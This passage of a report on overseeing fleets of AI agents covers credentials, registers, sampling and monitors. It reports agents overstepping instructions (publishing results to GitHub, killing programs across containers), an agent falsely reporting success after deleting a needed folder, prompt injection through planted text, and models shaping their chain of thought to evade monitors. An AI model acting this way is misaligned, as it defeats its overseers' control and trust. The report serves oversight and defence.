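This problem has a technical solution, at least for agents that a deployer runs on its own software. *L3M* (2026) proposes a design in which an agent can start another only by sending a request to the software that runs it. The software checks the parent's permissions and refuses the request if the child would get more. The right to start agents is itself a permission, and can be limited to temporary helpers that end with the call that started them. A parent with a budget of 1,000 units that lends 400 to a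 child has 600 left, so the parent and all its descendants together can never spend more than 1,000. Shutting down an agent also shuts down all its descendants.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

Having one agent check another's work is most useful if the two make different mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, tested this with small language models on questions that had two possible answers. They measured the correlation between agents' errors, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the agents always err together. It averaged 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. They then used the formula

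N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

to convert N agents into an equivalent number of independent ones. Ten copies of one model were worth about 1.4 independent agents, and ten agents from different models about 2.2. Adding copies hardly helps, because N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ. By this formula, even 30,000 copies would be worth less than 1.5 independent agents.

One cause is preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards the answers people prefer. In a 70-billion-parameter model, this step raised ρ from 0.47 to 0.75, although it also made the model more accurate. Giving copies different roles, such as sceptic or specialist, lowered ρ from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy.

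Answering questions with two possible answers is very different from making tool calls, and these questions were about popular misconceptions, which may have raised the correlation. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations (0.74–0.82) between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, some of which may have been in the models' training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

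A monitor that fails on the same hard cases as the agents is no help with those cases, whatever the reason for the overlap. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on what one would expect of independent models, since some questions may be hard for all of them, but this makes little difference to a supervisor. Using models from several companies doesn't guarantee that they fail on different cases, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out, so a deployer has to test whether they do.

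Aircraft of one type share design faults too, which is why regulators sometimes ground a whole type. But they have different crews, who can notice a fault and work around it.

### Prompt injection

Collision avoidance equipment receives numbers and a few fixed messages from other aircraft. False data could make it advise a climb when it should advise a descent, but couldn't give it a new task. An agent receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. A prompt injection attack exploits this by placing instructions in a model's input and getting the model to follow them. In an indirect attack, the instructions are in a web page, email or document that the agent reads during its work, and the user may never see them. For example, an attacker who could write to the log of the sales-report server might add a line telling the agent to send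 the customer database to an outside address.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to redirect agents built on 13 leading models. About 3% succeeded, and every model was vulnerable. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though newer models have since replaced both.

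These figures don't show how often agents will be redirected in ordinary use, because every participant was trying to redirect them. But even at a 0.5% success rate, an attacker who could make 139 independent attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. Some attack strategies in the competition also worked on several model families, so a planted web page could redirect many agents in a fleet, even if they run on different models.

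### Certification for defined operating conditions

Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) points out that there is no certificate for vehicles in general. The corresponding concept for automated vehicles is the operational design domain, the set of conditions under which a system is meant to work safely. A self-driving car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. The conditions can include rules as well as physical limits. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that could cross a crowded hospital corridor, though hospital policy forbids it at certain hours. None of the guarantees about a system's behaviour apply outside its domain.

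Defining these conditions is difficult even for vehicles. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) divide the task into setting a range for each condition, such as altitude, and describing how the conditions affect one another, such as how weather changes an aircraft's landing speed. The ranges are often obvious, but some of the relationships are almost impossible to specify in advance, so the paper proposes deriving the conditions from records of actual operation.

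A general-purpose agent has no such boundary. Khlaaf argues that this makes a general model's risk intractable to assess, because the model has too many possible uses. The lack of a boundary also causes legal problems. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the EU's AI Act is based on the tacit assumption that a system has clear bounds when it is deployed and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards.

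An agent with a narrow job is still hard to supervise if the conditions it will work in are undefined. In a second vending-machine trial, an improved system did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, where the task was the same but the customers were different, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

So the deployer has to set the boundary. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes specifying the use, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure, and identifies 52 candidate uses in finance alone. When several agents work together, the boundary also has to cover the messages, tasks and credentials they pass to one another. For the agent that repairs the sales report, a deployer could limit it to one server, let it read the logs and delete files only from a temporary folder, and bar it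 from sending anything outside the company.

Under the same proposal, an agent should recognise when it has left its domain and then halt, refuse or ask for help. This is a useful backup, but a deployer shouldn't rely on it. Rabanser and colleagues found that, on open-ended tasks, newer models were not noticeably better than older ones at telling their successes from their failures. Software outside the agent can enforce a limit such as "only this folder", but it can't enforce "only files that nobody needs" unless someone has recorded which files those are.

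### Where agents are easier to supervise

An airliner has to keep flying while its crew and controllers work out what to do, but a deployer can usually pause an agent between tool calls for as long as necessary. The exception is an agent that has left something half done, for example after shutting down a server to repair it.

Deployers can copy an agent and all the text it has received, then run the copies from the same point under different conditions. Aircraft accident investigators can do this only in simulation. Even identical runs can diverge, so a rerun shows what the agent might have done, and several reruns give a better idea of the possibilities than one.

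Agent logs can also be more complete than flight recordings. Everything an agent reads and every call it makes passes through software that can store it. *Inside the Scaffold* reports that OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, logs the starting of sub-agents. A deployer can also store a copy of an agent's log elsewhere while the agent is running, whereas MH370's flight recorders sank with the aircraft.

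Deployers can make agents more predictable by giving them fewer tools. Going from 20 tools to five reduces the number of possible ten-call sequences about a millionfold, to roughly 10 million. Cho and colleagues also found that, on a set of customer-service tasks, one map of action types accounted for every step taken by four different models. This suggests that the tools, tasks and prompts, which the deployer controls, largely determined what the agents did and may matter more than the model.

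Rabanser and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Over two years of new models, reliability improved moderately on structured customer-service tasks but hardly at all on open-ended tasks. The two sets also differed in other ways, so structure may not fully explain the gap. Neither study shows that an agent will remain predictable when its tasks change.

### Self-driving cars and small drones

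The contrast with airliners makes vehicles in general seem more predictable than they are. A self-driving car obeys the same physics as any other car, but its safety also depends on road markings, weather, and what pedestrians and other drivers do next. A fixed minimum distance would help little on a city street, where cars routinely pass within a metre or two of each other.

Engineers can instead define safety by the effect on others. Khlaaf gives the example of requiring that a self-driving car not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user brake, accelerate or turn at more than 2 metres per second squared. The gap this requires varies with speed and position, but anyone can check whether the car followed the rule. The same approach could work for agents. A deployer could forbid an agent from changing a file that another agent is using, without defining how far apart the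 two agents are.

Small drones show how much of aviation's collision avoidance depends on the type of aircraft. Many cannot climb or descend as fast as an airliner, so ACAS X also tells them to turn. Katz and colleagues explain that this makes coordination harder. When two aircraft avoid each other by climbing or descending, they should always go in opposite directions. When they turn, they should turn in opposite directions if one is overtaking the other, but in the same direction if they meet head-on. If their paths cross, the best combination is less clear, and engineers had to compute a separate table for it. The state of a drone encounter still fits into seven variables, so drones remain much more like airliners than like agents.

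### Which parts of the aviation model carry over

Giving each agent an identity works, as it does in aviation, because it doesn't require predicting what the agent will do. Identity matters even more for agents than for aircraft because agents can start other agents. The deployer has to assign the identity and make sure the agent cannot change it.

Layered protection also carries over. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight. In real-time oversight, people correct or stop individual actions. In systemic oversight, developers study behaviour over many tasks and redesign the system. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. But layers help much less if they tend to miss the same actions. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful tool calls. If their failures are independent, only 1% will get past both. If the second misses 70% of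 the calls the first missed, 7% will get past both. At least one layer should therefore work differently from the others, for example by applying fixed rules instead of using a language model.

Independent records are also useful for supervising agents, if the agents can't alter them. They are especially valuable because an agent's own account of its work can be wrong. For example, the agent that deleted a needed folder reported success.

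No universal separation distance applies to agents, so deployers need separate rules for who may change each shared resource and when. Trajectory prediction does not transfer to agents either. TCAS can warn a crew well before a possible collision because two aircraft take time to meet, but an agent can go from harmless to harmful in a single call. A monitor therefore has to check each consequential call before it runs, and the deployer has to decide in advance which calls the agent may make.

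## Knowing which agents are running and how closely to watch each

Supervisors can't watch an agent they don't know about, so oversight starts with a register of every agent in the fleet. Software updates the register whenever an agent starts, changes or stops. When an alert comes in, a supervisor should be able to look up what the agent is, what it could damage and whom to call.

### What goes in the register

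The table shows a possible entry for the agent that repairs the sales report.

| Field | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unique identifier | report-repair:7f3a | Distinguishes this agent from other copies |
| Accountable owner | Head of sales data | Gives supervisors a person who can answer for the agent |
| Model and version | Model name, September release | Lets the deployer find every agent that shares a faulty model |
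| Tools | Read file, delete file, run report | Shows what kinds of action the agent can take |
| Permissions | Read logs on one server; delete only in the temporary folder | Shows where the agent can use those tools |
| Parent agent | None | Lets supervisors trace a helper to the agent that started it |
| Start and expiry | 06:00; 06:30 | Reveals agents still running after their task should have ended |

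Tools and permissions need separate fields because two agents with the same delete tool can pose very different risks. One may be able to delete files only in a temporary folder, and the other anywhere on a disk.

The identifier has to refer to one running copy of a system, which Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) call an instance in *IDs for AI Systems*. They compare the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to the maintenance and incident history of one particular plane. Their simplest design has two parts, one shared by all copies of a system and one unique to the instance. When a user reloads an agent from a saved state, the agent keeps its identifier because its history still helps to explain its behaviour. If a user splits a run into two branches, each branch gets a new identifier linked to the original. If the model changes, so does the shared part of the identifier.

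People can't maintain such a list by hand. If agents in the example fleet run for 20 minutes on average, 90,000 start every hour, or 25 a second. The software that starts an agent therefore has to create its entry before the first tool call. People can set the owner, tools and permissions once for each type of agent.

### Giving each agent its own credentials

A credential is a password, key or token that shows a computer system who is making a request. An agent that uses an employee's login can do everything the employee can, and the deployer can't cut off its access without locking the employee out too. In August 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, argued that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and access rights, linked to the identity of the user or system that operates them.

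Deployers can do much of this with OAuth, a standard that already lets people give an app limited access to an account without revealing their password. According to Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, it is also the main way that MCP authorises agents. For the sales-report agent, the process could work like this:

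1. The software that starts the agent registers it and obtains a cryptographic identity for it. SPIFFE, a framework for identifying running programs, is one way to do this.
2. An employee approves the task. An authorisation server then issues a token that names both the employee and the agent, lists the permitted actions and expires after 30 minutes.
3. The agent's software attaches the token to each tool call.
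4. The server that holds the report checks the token before carrying out the call, and records both names.

Anyone who steals the token can use it for at most 30 minutes, and the deployer can cancel it sooner without affecting the employee. Tokens still need protection, and NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on this in September.

When an agent starts another agent, the second one needs its own identifier and token. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* describes exchanging tokens to give sub-agents permissions derived from the original ones. Suppose the sales-report agent starts a helper to search the logs. The helper's token should allow reading but not deleting, expire no later than the parent's, and list the whole chain of employee, first agent and helper. If the helper used the parent's token instead, it could delete files, and the records would show that the parent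 had deleted them.

Longer chains of agents are harder to handle. WorkOS, which sells identity software, points out that NIST considers it an open question how to treat a chain in which agent A starts agent B, which then calls agent C. Deployers whose designs depend on such chains can't yet rely on an established method.

Even a perfect credential shows only which agent is acting. An agent that follows instructions planted in a web page still has a valid token, so the attacker can exploit access that only the agent has. Security engineers call this a confused deputy attack. Narrow permissions limit the damage. If the sales-report agent's token doesn't cover the customer database, a planted instruction to send out that database will fail.

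People can also undermine the system. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity work, said in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* that some people give their agents too many of their own credentials, and that people who must approve too many requests stop paying attention to the requests.

### Identifiers that outsiders can read

A private register doesn't help a bank or website that receives a request from someone else's agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching identifiers to some of an agent's outputs. The designer has to decide which outputs need an identifier, who may see it, and whether it points to a particular agent or only shows that some agent was involved. An identifier can also link to an "agent card" with information about the underlying system, the instance, and the people and companies responsible.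 A bank could use the card to refuse agents that don't meet its security standards.

An identifier is useful only if others can't fake it. *IDs for AI Systems* describes three attacks. An attacker could alter an identifier on its way to the recipient, which encrypted connections protect against. They could invent an identifier and claim that a trusted deployer issued it, which digital signatures protect against. They could also attach a genuine identifier to a different agent, and preventing this requires a cryptographic link between the identifier and what the agent sends.

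In the same paper's example, a user's agent starts several others, through different deployers, to make scam phone calls. If each calling agent's identifier links back to the first agent, investigators can find the user behind all the calls. But a user can break the link by copying the instructions into a new agent by hand, or avoid identifiers by running the agents privately.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explains why existing credentials don't solve this problem. An OAuth token works with one service, so it can't connect an agent's activity across several services or link sub-agents to the agent that created them. Internet addresses can change, and several users may share one. The paper proposes supplementing identifiers with identity binding, which legally links an agent to a person or company, and certification, in which someone vouches for the agent's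 properties.

Certification can do more harm than good if nobody checks the certifiers. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often carried out no checks, and one study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it. Linking an agent to a responsible company is less ambitious and easier to verify.

### Standards

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) runs a project on agent identity. In a concept paper NIST released in February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked basic questions, such as what information an agent's identity should include and whether that identity should last longer than one task. The paper drew about 650 responses. Respondents disagreed on whether to adapt existing standards or replace them, but more favoured adapting them.

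The main result so far is the set of ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published in October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

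NIST plans a practice guide with worked examples. In November 2026, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still invited comments on the project. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies must now use for AI.) The concept paper excluded agents from untrusted outside sources, for which portable identifiers would matter most. NIST has since widened the project to include consumer uses.

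*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, also sets out principles for agent identity. Deployers can use existing standards now for agents that act directly for a user, but will probably need to change how they handle longer chains of delegation.

### Who can see which agents

Model developers see only requests, so they must infer which agents sent them. Chace explains that requests with the same standing instructions, tool definitions and timing pattern almost certainly come from one agent, while a hundred different sets of instructions suggest a hundred agents. This works better for counting agent designs than for counting running copies, because thousands of identical agents could look like one.

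Cloud platforms can count their registered agents more precisely. Microsoft's Foundry, for example, traces each agent's steps and reports its cost and usage for each session and tool call, including for some agents built with other companies' software. Amazon and Google offer similar services. But these platforms miss agents that call a developer's model directly. If an employee runs a script that does this from a laptop, only the developer can see the requests. If the script uses a model downloaded to the laptop, neither the developer nor the cloud platform can see the agent's activity.

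Other companies may still notice such agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that computing providers could spot large deployments, because running thousands of agents takes a lot of computing power. Banks and other services could also require identifiers before letting an agent act. A fleet on rented machines is therefore hard to hide completely, though a single agent on a private computer can easily go undetected until it does something noticeable.

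### Finding agents that nobody registered

A deployer can learn more about its own fleet than any of these companies can, because it controls the network and the accounts its agents use.

An organisation can send all outgoing network traffic through one gateway and list the machines that contact model developers. A machine that does so regularly but has no agent in the register needs investigation, though it may only belong to an employee who uses a chatbot. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes guidance from NIST and two US security agencies that recommends such a gateway and a strict list of permitted connections. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test agents, and one of the risks it covers is agents running models where nobody is monitoring them.

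The deployer can also list every account, key and outside application with access to its systems, and ask who is responsible for any that don't match the register. Account activity can also reveal agents. For example, an employee's account that makes a request every minute through the night is probably being used by an agent. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga recommends using the logs of the systems that agents act on to work out what each agent normally does. These logs are useful evidence because the agents don't write them.

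Each search can miss some agents. An agent that runs on a downloaded model never contacts a developer, so only its use of accounts or computing power will reveal it. An agent that operates a browser at human speed under an employee's login may look just like the employee. The deployer can reduce the problem by issuing credentials only to registered agents, so that unregistered agents have to use someone else's.

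### A register shared between organisations

A shared register would combine these partial views and could show which failures are spreading, if it included them. It could also help outsiders. According to the Mitiga executive, four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, and about half reached an outside party. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach. If an agent had presented an identifier, a victim who could look it up would know on the first day whom to contact.

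The main objection is privacy, because records about agents become records about their users as agents take over more of people's activities. *IDs for AI Systems* warns that the times and details of an agent's actions could identify someone even without a name, and that governments could force deployers to reveal users' identities. Attackers could use the same information to choose valuable targets.

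Companies also have commercial reasons to object. A full list of a company's agents and their tools would show competitors which work it was automating. If banks and websites accepted only agents from approved deployers, customers would have less choice and the largest deployers would gain power.

These objections are strong against a register that records everything agents do, but much weaker against one that lists only each agent's identifier, deployer and emergency contact. The deployer or a trusted intermediary could keep the user's identity and disclose it only when the law requires, much as internet providers do in criminal investigations. The register could start with agents that move large sums or contact people, the two uses for which *IDs for AI Systems* considers identifiers most justified. It would not reveal criminals who run their own agents, or show how many agents exist.

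### Three factors that determine how closely to watch

The register shows what each agent can do, and the deployer can use this to decide how much attention it needs. Partnership on AI bases the decision on three factors:

- Stakes are how serious a failure could be. Summarising content and scheduling are low-stakes tasks, while handling financial data or changing critical code is high-stakes.
- Reversibility is how easily someone can undo an action. Partnership on AI classes payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible.
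- Affordances are what the agent's design enables it to do. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions has wide affordances. One that follows a fixed workflow has narrow ones.

A deployer shouldn't average the three factors, because a narrow agent can still lose a lot of money. It makes more sense to use stakes and reversibility to decide which actions need a check before they happen, and affordances to decide what kind of check. Fixed rules may be enough for an agent with three tools, but they can't cover everything an agent with a command line might do. The deployer should also apply the factors to each kind of tool call, since one agent may make both harmless and dangerous calls.

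| | Meeting summariser | Coding agent with production access | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Low, unless the meeting is confidential | High | High |
| Reversibility | Easy for a draft, impossible for a sent email | Easy for most code, difficult for deleted data | Usually impossible |
| Affordances | Narrow | Wide | Narrow |
| Before an action | Check the recipients of any email | Check every change to production | Check every payment |
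| Other activity | Sample | Sample work in the test environment | Review totals and unusual patterns |

A meeting summariser that only shows its user a draft needs little attention, but one that can email the summary could send confidential discussions to the wrong people. A simple rule that compares the recipients with the list of attendees would prevent most such mistakes.

Production means the live systems that customers and staff depend on. A coding agent may spend most of its time in a test environment, where mistakes do little harm, and then make one change to production that stops a company's website. The deployer can give the agent separate credentials for the two environments, so that a monitor can immediately identify calls to production. The deployer can also make some actions reversible, for example by saving a copy of a database before the agent changes it.

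The payments agent's narrow task makes it easier to check. Software can confirm that each payee is on an approved list and that the amount matches an invoice, and refer large payments to a person for review. The agent needs an hourly limit as well as a limit on each payment, because an agent limited to $500 per payment could send out $30,000 an hour by making 60 payments.

### Sampling low-risk activity

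Srikumar and Nguyen argue that many companies choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets rather than risk. They recommend concentrating monitoring on high-stakes deployments. They also note that network security teams coped with growing traffic partly by recording only a sample, such as one packet in 1,000.

If 90% of the example fleet's tool calls are low-risk, that is 1.62 million calls an hour, and checking one in 1,000 means checking 1,620 an hour. This sample will quickly reveal common problems but is poor at finding rare ones. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 calls will happen about 16 times an hour but appear in the sample about once every 62 hours, by which time it will have happened about 1,000 times.

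If the deployer examines a fraction p of calls at random, the chance of seeing at least one of k harmful calls is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Checking a random one in 1,000 calls has a 99.9% chance of missing any single harmful call. It takes 693 harmful calls to have an even chance of catching at least one, and 2,995 to have a 95% chance. Sampling is therefore unsuitable for any action that could cause serious harm the first time.

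A sample with no problems can also give false reassurance. If reviewers examine 1,620 calls and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one call in 540 is harmful, which could still mean 3,000 harmful calls an hour. After 24 hours without a problem, that limit falls to about 125 an hour. Both limits assume reviewers recognise every harmful call they see.

Some harm is visible only across several calls, such as reading a confidential file and then sending its contents to an outside address. If the deployer samples one call in 1,000 independently, it has a one-in-a-million chance of picking both. It should instead pick one task in 1,000 and examine every call in it. Srikumar and Nguyen describe running a lightweight check on all traffic and saving detailed analysis for whatever it flags. This can catch a single harmful call, but only if the lightweight check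 flags it.

The deployer also has to keep the risk levels up to date. If someone gives the meeting summariser an email tool, the change in its register entry should trigger a new assessment before the agent can use the tool.

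## Detecting trouble while it can still be stopped

Monitors differ mainly in whether they examine a single tool call, an agent's chain of thought, a whole task, or the activity of the entire fleet. Each kind catches some harm the others miss, so deployers usually combine them.

Every monitor flags some harmless tool calls and misses some harmful ones. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless calls it flags. Its recall is the share of harmful calls it flags, so a monitor with 80% recall misses one harmful call in five. Setting a monitor to flag more calls usually raises both figures.

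### Fixed rules and statistical checks

The simplest monitor is a list of rules that ordinary software applies to each tool call, such as a ban on deletions outside a temporary folder. Rules are fast, cost little to run, and give the same answer every time, and text planted in a web page can't change them.

Rules can also identify calls that need no further check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes auto mode, a setting in which software, instead of the user, approves the coding agent's actions. Tools that only read or search files always run. So do edits inside the project folder, because users can review and reverse them. A language model decides whether to allow most other calls, including shell commands, web requests and starting sub-agents. Many users had set rules that always allowed programs such as the Python interpreter, which can run almost any command. Auto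 mode suspends those rules because otherwise the most dangerous commands would run without the model checking them.

A rule misses whatever its author didn't foresee, and it can't take much context into account.

Statistical anomaly detection compares an agent's activity with a record of normal activity. For example, a deployer can track how many files each type of agent reads in an hour, which servers it contacts and how often its calls fail, and flag large departures from the record. This can reveal faults that nobody wrote a rule for, such as an agent that keeps submitting the same job. It is poor at catching a single wrong deletion among many correct ones. It also flags harmless activity that is new, which is common when general-purpose agents take on varied work.

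Engineers who monitor ordinary software have the same difficulty. *Agentic Monitoring* (Congdon, 2026) reports that health measures general enough to apply to every service are mostly too noisy to produce useful alerts. In Congdon's prototype, an agent reads a service's code and writes a monitoring plan, ordinary software carries it out, and an agent investigates whatever the software flags. This gave cleaner signals than having an agent do all the monitoring, and cost much less. Congdon used it on software releases rather than on agents, but a deployer could try the same approach for each type of agent in its register.

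### Models that judge actions

A language model can consider what the user asked for. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and judges whether the user authorised the action. By default, it treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. In one case, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name. The classifier blocks such a call because the job might belong to someone else. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes another case, in which the classifier stopped an agent that was about to kill programs across roughly 2,000 containers and delete training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

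The classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations, because a persuasive but mistaken justification could sway it. It doesn't see the results of tool calls either, because they may contain planted instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier became worse at spotting agents that overstepped. A version that saw only tool calls missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Because the current design hides tool results, the classifier can't tell whether an agent that deletes job 123 looked up that number or made it up.

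A separate monitor scans the results of tool calls before the agent reads them. If the text looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the monitor adds a warning to it.

Sub-agents need extra checks because their instructions come from another agent, and a task that no user requested can look like a user's request. Auto mode therefore checks a task when the parent agent hands it over. It also reviews everything the sub-agent did before the parent receives the result.

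In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change). The classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's recorded history, which the user hadn't mentioned. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

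### Models that judge whole sequences

To catch harm that emerges only over several calls, a monitor has to read those calls together. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model behaved in ways that tests before deployment hadn't revealed. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's chat system, but it also published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

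OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions so far, because each step may look acceptable even if the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. The monitor looks for signs that the agent is working around a limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent should continue.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. However, it published no error rates, and the model didn't always repeat its original behaviour in the replays. In at least one miss, the model had issued a command to stop every program it was allowed to stop on one machine, and this did no harm only because the command timed out. OpenAI restored limited access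 and said it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since.

Judging whole sequences also takes more computing. If each call adds one page to an agent's record, a monitor that rereads the record at each of 60 calls reads 1,830 pages. A monitor that looks only at the latest call reads 60. Saving the results of processing earlier pages can reduce the computing needed. The deployer could also run the check after every tenth call, which reduces the reading to 210 pages, but then a harmful sequence could continue for nine more calls before the next check.

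### Reading the chain of thought

An agent's chain of thought can reveal a harmful plan before the agent acts on it. It can also help explain an ambiguous action. For example, if an agent performs badly on a safety test, its actions alone may not show whether it tried and failed or deliberately underperformed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), highly destructive actions are usually recognisable without the chain of thought, but subtler misbehaviour may not be.

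OpenAI measures how much a model's chain of thought helps a monitor. The model performs tasks, and a second model, the monitor, has to work out what the first one did, for example whether a hint changed its answer. The monitor sees only the chain of thought, only the actions, or both. Its score combines how often it detects the behaviour when it is present and how often it correctly rules it out when it is not. Monitors that see the chain of thought do substantially better than those that see only actions, and longer chains of thought generally help more.

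GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when the monitor saw only the chain of thought. It also scored lower for most reasoning lengths when the monitor saw everything. This is mainly because Astra writes shorter chains of thought, some nearly empty, which often leave out the evidence a monitor needs. The gap narrows when Astra reasons at length but remains in some tests, including one on destructive actions. Astra scored higher than Sol when the monitor saw only actions, though OpenAI attributes part of that gain to flaws in the tests.

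Astra is also better at controlling the form of its chain of thought. When OpenAI gave models instructions such as "reason only in lowercase letters", Astra complied in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Sol complied in 16.1%, and the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. The better a model can shape this text on request, the less a supervisor can rely on it as a faithful record of how the model reached its decision. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute also suggest that the length of task Astra can do without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

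These results don't show that Astra misbehaves more than Sol. Astra respected restrictions more often in OpenAI's other tests, and most of the evidence that it can avoid detection comes from tests in which it was told to try. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so harmful tasks that require a lot of reasoning should still leave visible evidence.

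OpenAI doesn't know why Astra gained so much control over its chain of thought. The company is fairly confident that it did little or no direct training on the chain of thought, and it doubts that the model's design is responsible. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several outside experts fear that other companies will copy and extend Astra's "looped" design until people can't read models' reasoning at all. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard.

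Pachocki co-authored a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI now says it won't accept a decline in monitorability beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it hasn't said what the limit is.

A deployer should treat a worrying chain of thought as a reason to intervene, but shouldn't treat a reassuring one as proof that an action is safe. Some developers give customers only a summary of the chain of thought, so the deployer may not have the full text.

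### Blocking a call or checking it alongside

A blocking monitor holds a tool call until the check is finished, which can prevent harm but slows the agent down. A monitor that runs alongside the agent adds no delay, but the call may already have done damage by the time an alert appears.

Developers rarely publish exact delays, so the times in the table are estimates based on a monitoring model that takes half a second to start answering and then writes 100 tokens a second.

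| Monitor | When it usually runs | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Before the call | Under 0.01 seconds |
| Model that answers only yes or no | Before the call | About 0.5 seconds |
| Model that writes 500 tokens of reasoning first | Before the call, if it looks suspicious | About 5.5 seconds |
| Model that reads the chain of thought | Before the call or alongside | 0.5 to 5.5 seconds if it blocks the call |
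| Model that reads the whole task | Usually alongside | None for the agent; an alert may take from seconds to minutes |
| Statistical checks | Alongside | None for the agent; an alert may take from minutes to an hour |

Auto mode saves time by running a quick yes-or-no filter and using slower reasoning only on the calls it flags. The filter flags 8.5% of harmless calls. If the filter takes 0.5 seconds and the reasoning adds 5 seconds, the average delay for harmless calls is about 0.9 seconds. An agent that makes 60 such calls an hour would lose less than a minute, compared with five and a half minutes if every call required reasoning.

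A deployer can also combine the two approaches. It could let an agent read files while a slow monitor runs in parallel, but hold any payment or deletion until the monitor has checked the agent's work so far. The agent would then wait only before actions that are hard to undo.

How much a mistaken block matters also depends on what happens after it. In auto mode, the blocked agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach, so a false alarm usually leads to just one more attempt, without taking up anyone's time. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software prompts a person to take over, or ends the session if nobody is available.

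### How often monitors are wrong

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 real cases of an agent overstepping, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless calls flagged | Real overstepping missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Reasoning removes most false alarms but also clears some calls that the filter rightly flagged. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so even if they are representative, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

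In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one of the permission requests they saw with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

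Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen differently for riskier work.

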